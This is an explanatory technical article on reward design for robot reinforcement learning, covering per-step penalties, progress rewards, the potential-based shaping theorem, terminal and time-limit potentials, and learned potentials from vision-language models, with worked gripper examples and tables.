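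RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, penalizes each step instead of discounting. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to −1 per step, except on the final step, where it is 0 for a success and −C_fail for a failure. The return from a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps before the last one. Hovering always reduces the return, but a quick failure could have a higher return than a slow success if C_fail were small.

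In the worked example, success on the last permitted step would return −199, so C_fail would have to exceed 199 to rank every success above every failure. RECAP's tasks are much longer. Its simpler laundry task allows 200 seconds at 50 commands a second, or 10,000 steps, so by the same rule C_fail would have to be about 10,000. Amin and colleagues say only that C_fail is a large constant, chosen so that failed episodes have low values. They use each task's maximum episode length to rescale its predicted values to between −1 and 0, so that one critic can be used for tasks of very different durations.

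Penalizing each step also suits long tasks better than heavy discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a bonus of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004, while RECAP's penalty of 1 per step stays the same throughout the episode. RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, but it also changed how the policy learned, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

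Other recent work combines a similar terminal reward with different step rewards and rules for ending episodes. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses a reward of 0 or 1 after each episode and resets the robot on success. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues, 2026) combines a high success reward with shaping and a time penalty for simulated arms. A failure such as dropping the object ends the episode with zero or negative reward. If that reward is zero, the arm has a small incentive to fail early and avoid further time penalties, so the success reward must be large enough to outweigh it.

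Some researchers have also replaced the human judge with a model. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a model to estimate progress and gives a completion reward of 1 once the estimate reaches 95%, in addition to shaping rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) trained a real arm with a reward of 1 for success at the end of each episode, and compared a human judge with several vision-language models, which assess images using written instructions. Models that judged success more accurately on a separate benchmark produced better policies, but human judgements produced the best ones.

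## Step rewards for progress and the potential-based form

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, the program gained reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

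This was a progress reward, which depends on the change in distance since the last step. Unlike a closeness reward, it is zero when the arm stands still, but the arm can collect reward by moving over the same stretch repeatedly.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so each round trip gains 1. The agent can repeat the trip forever and accumulate more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, each round trip loses 2, which removes the incentive to repeat it.

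The same fault appears when the step reward depends on an event instead of a distance. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that earns extra reward for getting the ball. It may learn to vibrate against the ball, touching it again and again, and never try to score.

### A gripper that profits from stepping back

Suppose the gripper receives a reward of max(0, progress) at each step, where progress is the reduction in distance to the target divided by 0.50 m. A full step towards the target gives a reward of 0.04, and a step away gives zero.

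When the gripper is 0.04 m from the target, it can finish on the next move. With B = 1, that move earns 1.04. Alternatively, it can step back to 0.06 m and return to 0.04 m, over and over. It earns 0.04 on every second step, so the return is

0.04γ + 0.04γ³ + 0.04γ⁵ + … = 0.04γ/(1 − γ²) ≈ 1.99.

Moving back and forth forever therefore earns almost twice as much as finishing. The time limit makes little difference, because a gripper that oscillates for 176 of its remaining 177 steps and finishes on the last still earns about 1.83.

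The oscillation earns about as much as a constant reward of 0.02 per step, so the calculation is similar to the one for hovering. Finishing is better than oscillating only if the bonus B exceeds about 1.95. This threshold is far below the bonus of 62 required under the closeness reward 1 − tanh(10d), but it depends just as strongly on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed about 19.95.

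Measurement noise can also produce reward without any movement. If each distance reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.8 cm, the measured distance falls on about half of all steps even when the gripper is still. The one-sided reward is positive when the measured distance falls and zero when it rises, so it averages about 0.02 per step, as much as the gripper would get by oscillating on purpose. A signed progress reward also subtracts for increases, so the errors largely cancel.

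### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this problem in general. They start from a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number. When the arm moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal for the base reward plus F is also optimal for the base reward alone, and the reverse. This holds for any potential, any base reward and any dynamics. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

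According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method". Ng and colleagues added a partial converse about what can go wrong with every other form.

For the gripper, a natural potential is Φ = −d/0.50, which is −1 at the start and rises as the gripper approaches the target. From the start, a full step towards the target earns 0.99 × (−0.96) + 1 = 0.0496, and a full step away earns −0.0296. Apart from the small effect of γ, this rewards progress and penalizes retreat. The guarantee also requires Φ = 0 at terminal states.

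#### The telescoping sum

Over an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. Every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The arm cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the episode begins before it acts. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out this sum for finite episodes and notes that the other term, which contains the terminal potential, does depend on the arm's actions, so the terminal potential must be zero. Every gripper episode that terminates then receives a total shaping reward of −Φ(s₀) = 1.

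| Behaviour | Base return, B = 1 | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.794 | 1 | 1.794 |
| Wander and succeed on step 100 | 0.370 | 1 | 1.370 |
| Collide on the first step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Here only the base reward differs between success and failure, so any positive bonus makes success score higher. Under the step reward −d, the bonus had to exceed about 6.4 for the direct route to score higher than an immediate collision.

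In the table, a collision on the first step gives the full shaping reward of 1 at once because the potential jumps from −1 to 0. This adds no incentive to crash, since the gripper would have collected shaping with the same discounted value in any other episode, only later.

The gripper receives a reward of 0.01 per step for standing still at 0.50 m, because γΦ − Φ is positive when Φ is negative. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these rewards is also 1. In 200 steps the gripper receives about 0.866 of this, and the critic's estimate of future reward supplies the other 0.134 if the algorithm treats the time limit as a truncation.

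Oscillating no longer increases the return either. From 0.04 m, the step back earns a shaping reward of −0.0388 and the return step earns 0.0408, so the round trip gains 0.0016 after discounting. But it also delays the 0.08 shaping reward for finishing by two steps, which reduces that reward's discounted value by the same 0.0016. The net effect is a loss of 0.0199 from delaying the success bonus. Parr's intuition for the theorem is that the shaping rewards around every cycle sum to zero, which is exactly right when there is no discounting.

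#### The proof from action values

The telescoping sum compares whole episodes. A second argument shows what happens to each decision. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an arm can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

where r is the base reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

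Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γQ̂(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ is the action value under the shaped reward. Shaping changes every action value in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the order of the actions and the best action stay the same. Klassen gives this proof for the case where a′ is always the best next action, and notes that the identity holds for any policy.

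The next table shows the first decision in the worked example, for a gripper that takes the direct route after this step.

| First action | Shaping paid on this step | Value without shaping | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full step towards the target | 0.0496 | 0.794 | 1.794 |
| Stand still | 0.0100 | 0.786 | 1.786 |
| Full step away | −0.0296 | 0.778 | 1.778 |

Each value rises by 1, so the differences between actions stay at 0.008. The immediate rewards differ by about 0.04, five times as much, but later rewards offset the excess because a gripper that steps away will receive more shaping reward for recovering the lost distance.

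From a given starting state, potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best policy. For example, a policy that takes the direct route in 90% of episodes and fails in the rest scores 0.9 × 0.794 = 0.714 higher than one that always stops 0.04 m short. Under the closeness reward −d, a policy that always stopped just short could score higher than one that usually succeeded.

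#### Closeness formulas as potentials

Any function of the state can serve as the potential, so a designer can keep a closeness formula and use it as Φ. One example is Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), again set to zero at terminal states. At 0.04 m, Φ is 0.62. A gripper that hovers there loses about 0.0062 of reward per step, for a discounted total of 0.62 if it hovers forever.

If it finishes instead, the potential drops from 0.62 to zero, so the final move subtracts 0.62 and adds the bonus B. With B = 1, finishing is worth 0.38 and hovering forever is worth −0.62, a difference equal to the bonus. The same formula required a bonus above 62 when used directly as a step reward, but works with any positive bonus when used as a potential.

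The penalty on the step that completes the task offsets the shaping reward the gripper received earlier, when the potential rose from almost zero to 0.62 during its approach. This penalty may look like a mistake in a training log.

### Shaping as a force field

The name "potential" comes from physics. Lifting a box from the floor to a shelf takes the same work against gravity whichever path the box follows, and lowering it returns that work. Gravity is a conservative force because the work depends only on the start and end points. Friction is not conservative, because a longer path takes more work and moving the box back recovers none of it.

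*Calculus on MDPs* formalizes this comparison by treating potential as height and the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a gradient. With discounting, two finite paths between the same states have the same total shaping reward only if they also have the same number of steps, because later rewards are worth less.

For endless episodes, a reward is conservative if all paths from the same starting state have the same return. These rewards are exactly the shaping rewards that bounded potentials produce.

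The framework also includes a local test that compares the returns of two different two-step paths with the same start and end. If the returns differ, the reward cannot be potential-based. The difference corresponds to curl in physics, which measures how much a field circulates.

For the gripper at 0.04 m, one path is a step back followed by a step forward, and the other is standing still twice.

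| Step reward | Back, then forward | Stand still twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, progress) | 0.0396 | 0 | 0.0396 |
| Closeness, 1 − tanh(10d) | 1.077 | 1.234 | −0.157 |
| Potential-based, Φ = −d/0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0 |

The one-sided reward gives a higher return for oscillating, and the closeness reward gives a higher return for standing still. The potential-based reward gives the same return for both. Comparing one pair of paths can show that a reward is faulty, but not that it is sound. Checking every such pair is enough only if any two moves from a state can be followed by moves that lead to the same state on the next step. The gripper can do this in open space, as long as nothing ends the episode.

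### What the converse rules out

*Robusta* (2021), which uses the theorem in an unrelated application, also restates its other half. If a shaping reward does not come from any potential, there exist some dynamics and some base reward for which no optimal policy under the shaped reward is optimal for the original task. Such a reward may still be harmless in other environments, including the designer's.

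The proof constructs an environment to exploit the flaw. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014), which extended the theorem to games with several players, uses three states. From the first state, one action leads directly to the third, and another leads there through the second. Nothing further happens in the third state.

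Suppose the shaping reward totals Δ more along the longer route than along the direct one, and the base reward is Δ/2 on the direct route and zero elsewhere. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the base reward, but the longer route is better by Δ/2 after shaping. If Δ is negative, shaping instead switches the preference from the longer route to the direct one.

The gripper's oscillation has the same structure. Finishing from 0.04 m earns 0.04 under the one-sided reward. Stepping back, returning and then finishing earns about 0.0788, so Δ is 0.0388. Finishing at once earns 0.0199B more base reward. With B = 1 that is less than Δ, so the gripper oscillates. With B = 2 it is 0.0398, slightly more than Δ, so oscillating no longer increases the total reward, although the shaping reward still has the same flaw.

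#### How much a designer needs to know

Ng and colleagues say that other transformations may yield worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the problem. Their proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics and so must allow for a move from any state to any other. For a gripper, this includes jumping across the workspace in a single step. A designer might hope that ruling out such jumps would make more kinds of shaping safe.

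*Calculus on MDPs* shows that knowing part of the dynamics usually doesn't allow other forms of shaping. Suppose the designer knows which moves are impossible but is unsure about the rest, as with a grid whose walls could be anywhere. If shaping must preserve the optimal policies for every base reward and all the dynamics that remain possible, it must still use a bounded potential. This holds if, whenever a state could lead to either of two next states, separate actions could lead to each of them. The gripper meets this condition because different commands move it to different places.

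A designer who knows both the base reward and the actual dynamics has a much easier problem, because the shaping only has to work for one task, which the designer can check directly. For example, the closeness reward 1 − tanh(10d) with a success bonus of 100 is not potential-based, but the direct route is still the best policy in open space.

This may no longer hold if the environment changes. Suppose a wall leaves two routes to the target, one of 40 steps and one of 45. The longer route spends its first 30 steps about 0.10 m from the target, on the wrong side of the wall, while the shorter one quickly moves more than 0.30 m away. Taking the longer route reduces the discounted bonus by about 3.3 but adds roughly 6 in closeness rewards, so the shaped reward now favours the longer route. A potential-based reward would not have needed a new check when the wall was added.

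Researchers have also looked for general methods that start from an arbitrary shaping reward. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed learning a potential that changes during training and implicitly reproduces the designer's reward. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy. It presents a different method, which also allows shaping that no potential difference can express. This method does not contradict the converse, because it adapts the shaping to the task at hand, while the converse concerns a fixed shaping reward that must be safe for every task.

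### Progress rewards in robot manipulation

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI used a signed progress reward to train a robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. At each step, the reward was the angle to the target before the move minus the angle after it. The hand received a further 5 for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

Turning the block away from the target and back earns no net reward before discounting, so the hand could not exploit the reward as the bicycle did. Two orientations are never more than π radians apart, so net progress towards one target is worth at most about 3.1, less than the bonus for reaching it. The reward is close to the potential-based form but lacks the factor γ.

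#### Paying only for a new closest approach

A designer may not want to penalize the arm for retreating, since it sometimes has to back away to get round an obstacle. One alternative is to reward the arm only when it gets closer to its goal than at any earlier point in the episode. *Harmonic Mobile Manipulation* (Yang, Kim et al., 2023) used this reward to train a wheeled robot with an arm to open doors and fridges and to clean tables.

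Their reward for driving towards the object is

2 × max(d_closest − d_current, 0),

where d_closest is the smallest distance so far and d_current is the present one. The robot also receives 2 for reaching the object, after which the payments for approaching stop.

The formula resembles the one-sided reward that failed on the gripper, but it compares against the record instead of the previous step. The next table shows how the gripper would do under three progress rewards, each scaled by 0.50 m.

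| Move | One-sided | New closest approach | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 m to 0.04 m, first time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0408 |
| Back to 0.06 m | 0 | 0 | −0.0388 |
| To 0.04 m again | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0408 |

The gripper receives nothing for covering the same ground twice, so oscillating is worthless.

This bonus is a potential difference if the state includes m, the smallest distance reached so far. After each move, the new value m′ is the smaller of m and the current distance. The bonus is m − m′, which is zero unless the gripper gets closer than before. With Φ(s) = −m, the bonus equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step.

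Before discounting, the step rewards over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the smallest distance reached, however the arm moves, so the total can never exceed the starting distance. This reward differs slightly from the form in the theorem because it lacks the factor γ and its potential does not return to zero when the episode ends.

The closest-approach bonus is useful when an obstacle blocks the gripper's path. In the earlier example of a plate in front of the target, the gripper had to move away before it could approach again. The bonus does not penalize this detour, but it also gives no guidance, because the gripper receives no bonus until the 17th step, when it first gets closer to the target than before.

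The memory makes future reward harder for the critic to predict. Suppose the gripper is 0.20 m from the target. If it has never been closer, its next step forward earns a reward of 0.04. If it has already reached 0.04 m, that step earns nothing. A critic that receives only the current position gets the same input in both cases, so it has to predict an average. Yang and colleagues' network includes a recurrent unit, a component that carries information from one step to the next, so it could in principle track the closest distance so far.

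#### A weighted version for the arm

For the robot's arm, Yang and colleagues multiply the bonus by a factor that grows near the object. After combining their constants, the reward is

20 × exp(−5d) × max(d_closest − d, 0),

where d is the current distance from the end of the arm to the part of the object it has to reach. This is not an exact potential difference even if the state includes m. The factor uses the distance at the end of the step and applies it to all the ground covered in that step, so one long stride earns more than several short ones over the same ground.

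The effect is small for the gripper in the worked example. Moving from 0.50 m to 0.02 m in full steps of 0.02 m would earn about 3.46 before discounting. Half-length steps would earn about 3.37, and very small steps about 3.29. Faster movement earns slightly more, but the arm still cannot earn reward twice for the same stretch.

The approach rewards are also small compared with the task reward. A robot that starts 3 m from a door can earn at most 6 for driving up to it, plus the 2 for arriving. It can earn up to 80 for opening the door, in proportion to how far the door opens, and another 20 for completing the task. Closing the door subtracts the reward that opening it added, so closing and reopening it gains nothing before discounting.

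In simulation, the trained robots pushed doors open in 80% of attempts and opened fridges in 20%. Yang and colleagues did not compare the closest-approach bonus with other progress rewards, so we can't tell from these figures how much it helped.

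## Conditions under which the guarantee holds

The closest-approach bonus departs slightly from the theorem's form and does little harm, but similar departures can make other rewards exploitable. The guarantee holds only if the intermediate potentials in the telescoping sum cancel exactly and the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes.

### The potential at the end of an episode

Suppose Φ = 1 − d/0.50, where d is the gripper's distance from the target in metres. Φ is 0 at the gripper's starting position and rises towards 1 at the target. A program that computes Φ from distance alone returns 0.92 for a gripper that has crashed 0.04 m from the target. If the crash ends the episode on step 23, the failed attempt still earns 0.99²³ × 0.92, or about 0.73, in discounted shaping reward.

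| Behaviour | Total with Φ = 0 at the end | Total with Φ left as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, success on step 24 | 0.794 | 1.548 |
| Success on step 100 | 0.370 | 0.721 |
| Crash at 0.04 m on step 23 | 0 | 0.730 |
| Crash at the starting position | 0 | 0 |

With the potential left in place, the crash at 0.04 m scores higher than a success on step 100. If an obstacle beside the target makes every safe route 99 steps or longer, crashing into it scores higher than succeeding. Grześ's rule of zero potential at terminal states removes this incentive, because the arm then loses all its accumulated shaping reward when it crashes.

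The rule also determines whether a designer can safely add a constant to the potential. The potentials −d/0.50 and 1 − d/0.50 differ by 1 everywhere. If both are set to zero at terminal states, every terminated episode receives a total shaping reward of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so the ranking of policies is the same under both. But if the designer adds the constant at terminal states too, the shaping reward is 0.01 lower at every step, including the last, so long episodes lose more than short ones. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) therefore excludes terminal states when shifting a potential.

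In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) deliberately break the rule that the final potential must be zero. They first solve a simplified version of a task, such as moving between rooms on a coarse map, and use its optimal values as the potential for the detailed version. They object that under the zero rule, with a sparse base reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same return. For the gripper, an attempt that runs out of time 0.10 m from the target would score zero, as would one that never leaves the start. With a non-zero final potential, the first attempt scores about 0.107, so the arm has a lasting incentive to get closer.

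This incentive can change which policy is best, so Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the base reward alone and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the best policy for the original task as experience accumulates. The algorithm must be off-policy, able to learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, and exploration must keep trying every action. The proof does not establish how much experience is enough. In a short training run, the second learner may learn little about parts of the workspace that the first rarely visits.

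### Time limits

Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when an episode reaches its time limit. Müller and Kudenko say it must be zero there too. Shaping adds a state's potential when the arm reaches that state and subtracts it on the next step. If the episode ends before that subtraction, the arm keeps any nonzero potential from its last state.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, instead keep the usual potential at the time limit. They trained agents to cross small grids with walls or lava and set the potential to zero only at the goal and in the lava, which made early deaths more common. They show that at the time limit, the total shaping reward differs from −Φ(s₀) by at most γᵀ max|Φ|, so shaping can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most twice that amount.

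With the limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.04. With the gripper's 200-step limit, it is 0.134 at the same discount factor and would be 0.82 at 0.999. The bound is therefore reassuring only when discounting makes rewards at the end of the episode nearly worthless.

The correct choice depends on how the algorithm trains the critic at the cut-off. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a termination, it assigns zero value to everything afterwards. The final potential then stays in the return unless the designer removes it, so Müller and Kudenko's rule is right.

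If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a truncation, it adds γ times the critic's estimate for the last state. Under shaping, an accurate critic estimates V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), where V is the value without shaping. The last step's training target is then

r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}) + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}).

The final potential cancels, so the usual potential is the correct one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that shaping leaves the critic's training errors unchanged only if the algorithm handles the time limit this way.

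The next table shows the error in the last step's target for a gripper that runs out of time at d = 0.10 m, where Φ = 1 − d/0.50 = 0.80.

| Potential at the time limit | Algorithm treats the limit as a termination | Algorithm treats the limit as a truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No error | −0.79 |
| Usual value | +0.79 | No error |

The effect of both errors depends on where the gripper is when time runs out. Keeping the potential without the critic's estimate rewards the arm for running out of time near the target. Setting the potential to zero while still adding the critic's estimate penalizes the arm for ending near the target, since a gripper still at its starting position would lose nothing.

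If the task has a real deadline, the designer should treat it as a termination and use zero potential. The critic should also receive the time remaining as an input. A gripper resting at 0.10 m receives a shaping reward of −0.008 at each ordinary step but −0.80 at the last one, and without that input the critic cannot predict when the large penalty will come. If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, the designer should keep the usual potential and treat the limit as a truncation.

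### Potentials without a bound

An endless episode has no last step where the designer could set the potential to zero, so γᵀΦ(s_T) must shrink to zero as T grows. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the proof for this case assumes a bounded potential. Distance within a robot's workspace is bounded, so −d/0.50 meets the condition.

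An unbounded potential can fail. Suppose the arm can also turn a crank, once per step and without limit. The designer sets the potential to 0.99⁻ⁿ after n turns, so it starts at 1 and grows by about 1% with each turn. With γ = 0.99, discounting cancels this growth, so γᵀΦ(s_T) stays at 1 however long the arm keeps turning the crank.

Each turn earns a shaping reward of zero, so turning the crank forever has a return of zero. An arm that takes the direct route to the target earns 0.794 for success and −1 in shaping, a total of −0.206. Turning the crank forever is now the better policy, even though it earns no base reward.

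In a reaching task, the potential 1/d could cause a similar problem. Without a success zone, a gripper that halved d at each step would double its potential, much faster than discounting could offset. The 0.02 m success zone limits 1/d to 50, which satisfies the condition but still produces very large shaping rewards.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the guarantee can fail even if the potential is bounded. Suppose the potential is 2(1 − d/0.50), again zero at terminal states. A gripper that hovers at 0.04 m forever keeps 1.84 in shaping reward, while one that succeeds receives only the bonus of 1. Every episode of an undiscounted task must therefore terminate, so that the final step always removes the accumulated shaping reward.

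A potential that comes from a neural network needs a built-in limit. *Robo-Dopamine* trains a vision-language model to compare camera images from before and after a movement and predict the relative change in progress. Predicted gains are a share of the progress that remained, and predicted losses are a share of the progress already made. From a progress of 0.6, for example, a prediction of +50% gives 0.8 and a prediction of −50% gives 0.3. The running estimate therefore stays between 0 and 1. The method averages it with two other estimates, one relative to the starting images and one relative to images of the completed task.

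### The discount factor and the "semantic trap"

*Robo-Dopamine* uses this progress estimate as a potential Φ and sets the shaping reward to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. According to the paper, omitting γ would create a "semantic trap", in which the robot seeks a high-progress state and stays there without finishing the task.

The argument starts from the discounted sum of the plain differences. Each potential appears twice, once positively on arrival and once negatively on departure, but the negative term carries an extra factor of γ. A fraction 1 − γ of each potential therefore remains. Over an endless episode, the return is

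G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

Apart from the fixed first term, this is a closeness reward multiplied by 1 − γ. *Robo-Dopamine* concludes that the robot is better off accumulating progress values than completing the task.

The formula is correct, but it does not imply that the robot will stagnate. A robot that stands still at a progress of 0.9 earns nothing, because its progress does not change. If it finishes, its progress rises to 1 and it earns 0.1, so finishing is better at any discount factor.

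The formula gives the same answer. Staying at a progress of 0.9 forever returns −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, and finishing and then staying at 1 returns −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. Ending the episode on success does not change this, because the last difference already adds as much to the return as staying at 1 forever.

#### When the last move is risky

Stagnation can be the best policy if the last move is risky and success has no reward of its own. Suppose the robot is at a progress of 0.9 and the last move has a 70% chance of success. A failure reduces its progress to zero, and either outcome ends the episode. Under the plain difference, attempting the move is worth

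0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.20,

while standing still is worth zero. The next table compares this reward with three others at a discount factor of 0.99. The potential-based reward uses zero potential at both endings.

| Reward | Stand still forever | Attempt the last move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, no success reward | 0 | −0.20 | Stand still |
| Plain difference, success reward of 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Attempt |
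| Potential-based, success reward of 1 | −0.90 | −0.20 | Attempt |
| Progress itself at every step, success reward of 1 | 90 | 1.4 | Stand still |

The attempt is worth −0.20 in both the first and third rows. The potential-based reward makes the attempt worthwhile because standing still now earns a reward of −0.009 per step, or −0.90 over an endless episode. The attempt is better by 0.70, which equals the chance of success multiplied by the success reward.

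Adding a success reward to the plain difference fixes this example but does not restore the guarantee. With a success reward of 1, the robot should attempt the last move only if its chance of success is above 45%, whereas under the base reward alone it should attempt the move if it has any chance of success. OpenAI's block-turning reward was also a plain difference, but its larger success bonus made this distortion smaller.

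Dropping γ is more harmful if the designer still sets the terminal potential to zero. The last move from a progress of 0.9 then earns a shaping reward of −0.9, so even a certain success is worthwhile only if the success reward exceeds 0.9. This is another case of the hovering condition, because the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals potential-based shaping plus a closeness reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The success reward must therefore exceed (1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = Φ.

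#### What the ablation shows

*Robo-Dopamine* also tested its method with parts removed, on three real-robot tasks. The full method succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. Removing what the paper calls policy-invariant shaping caused the largest drop, to 41.3%, and the robots reached "good-enough" states and stopped there. Replacing the averaged progress estimate with any one of its three components lowered the success rate to between 62.5% and 70.0%.

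The result shows that the form of the reward mattered, but not which feature of it was responsible. The appendix lists the training settings, but not what replaced the shaping reward or whether the success reward of 1 remained. If the replacement was a plain difference without a success reward, or a reward equal to progress at every step, the table above predicts stagnation when the last move is risky. If it was a plain difference with the success reward, the missing γ explains stagnation only where the last move was quite likely to fail.

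*Robo-Dopamine* reports a 68.0% success rate for sparse-reward training on a larger set of eight real tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the replacement reward may have been worse than no shaping.

The published reward also departs from the theorem by adding γΦ(s′) on every step, including the one that completes the task. The accompanying proof covers only episodes that never end. If success ends the episode, the robot keeps a final potential of at least 0.95 on top of its success reward. This favours success here, but if an episode ended in failure at high progress, the robot would also keep most of its shaping reward.

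### Potentials that change during training

A potential learned during training changes as the network behind it improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can survive such changes. If Φₜ is the version in use at step t, the shaping reward must be

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The potential added on arrival at s′ comes from the same version of the potential function as the potential subtracted on the next departure from s′, so the two terms still cancel. According to Bahrpeyma, the theorem also requires that the base task stay fixed, that potentials be bounded if the task is endless, and that the potential at the end of each episode be fixed, normally at zero, if the task is episodic.

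Suppose the gripper arrives at 0.04 m when the potential there is 0.92, and an update lowers it to 0.50 before the next move. If the arrival uses the old value and the departure uses the new one, the arm keeps 0.42 of shaping reward that should have cancelled. If the potential of each state fell whenever the arm visited it, the arm could repeat this gain in one new state after another. Updating the potential only between episodes avoids this because each episode then uses a single version.

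#### Stored experience

Many off-policy algorithms store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, so a stored shaping reward may come from an outdated potential. Suppose the algorithm has stored a move from 0.06 m to 0.04 m, where the potential rose from 0.88 to 0.92. An update then halves the potential everywhere, to 0.44 and 0.46. If the algorithm recalculates only the potential at 0.04 m, the shaping reward becomes 0.99 × 0.46 − 0.88 = −0.42, a large penalty for moving towards the target. If it recalculates both potentials, the reward is 0.015.

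Bahrpeyma points out that updating only one term invalidates the guarantee, while updating both gives ordinary shaping with the latest potential. Each new potential leaves the best policy unchanged but shifts the values the critic has to learn. The theorem does not cover whether a neural network can track those shifts.

A potential can also depend on more than the current state. *Robo-Dopamine*'s running estimate adds up predicted changes since the start of the episode, so two routes to the same position may give different potentials. The sum still telescopes if each step starts from the estimate at which the previous step ended. But the state must then include that estimate, as with the closest-approach bonus, and the critic needs it to predict future rewards accurately.

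#### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026) apply several of these conditions in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. During training, they show a vision-language model pairs of camera images and ask which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these answers. They limit the score to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 0.9 and set it to zero at terminal states. After each update of the scoring network, they recalculate the shaping rewards of all stored transitions.

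The method was tested on simulated robot arms in two benchmarks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen. In a button-pressing task, the vision-language model's answers were only 59.4% accurate on a set of test images, but the arm learned faster than with a hand-designed dense reward. In two other tasks, the answers were no better than chance, but the arm still did slightly better than with the sparse reward alone.

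For comparison, Müller and Kudenko added a similar learned score directly to the sparse reward instead of using it as a potential. This helped in two tasks but interfered with learning in three others. Each comparison had only five training runs per method.

A further test, on opening a door, replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, the arm still learned to pursue the sparse reward, although these runs tended to start slowly. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a wrong potential can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. The theorem does not protect against errors in the base reward. In *Robo-Dopamine*, the progress estimate used for shaping also determines when the task counts as complete, so its errors can change the task.

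#### Potentials that depend on the next action

Making the potential favour particular actions as well as states is unsafe, because the proof from action values relies on every action's value in a given state falling by the same amount. If the potential depends on the action, the value of the action with the highest potential falls the most.

At the start of the worked example, a full step towards the target has a value of 0.794 and standing still has a value of 0.786. If the designer tries to encourage the forward step by giving it a potential of 0.01, and gives standing still a potential of zero, their shaped values become 0.784 and 0.786, so standing still now has the higher value.

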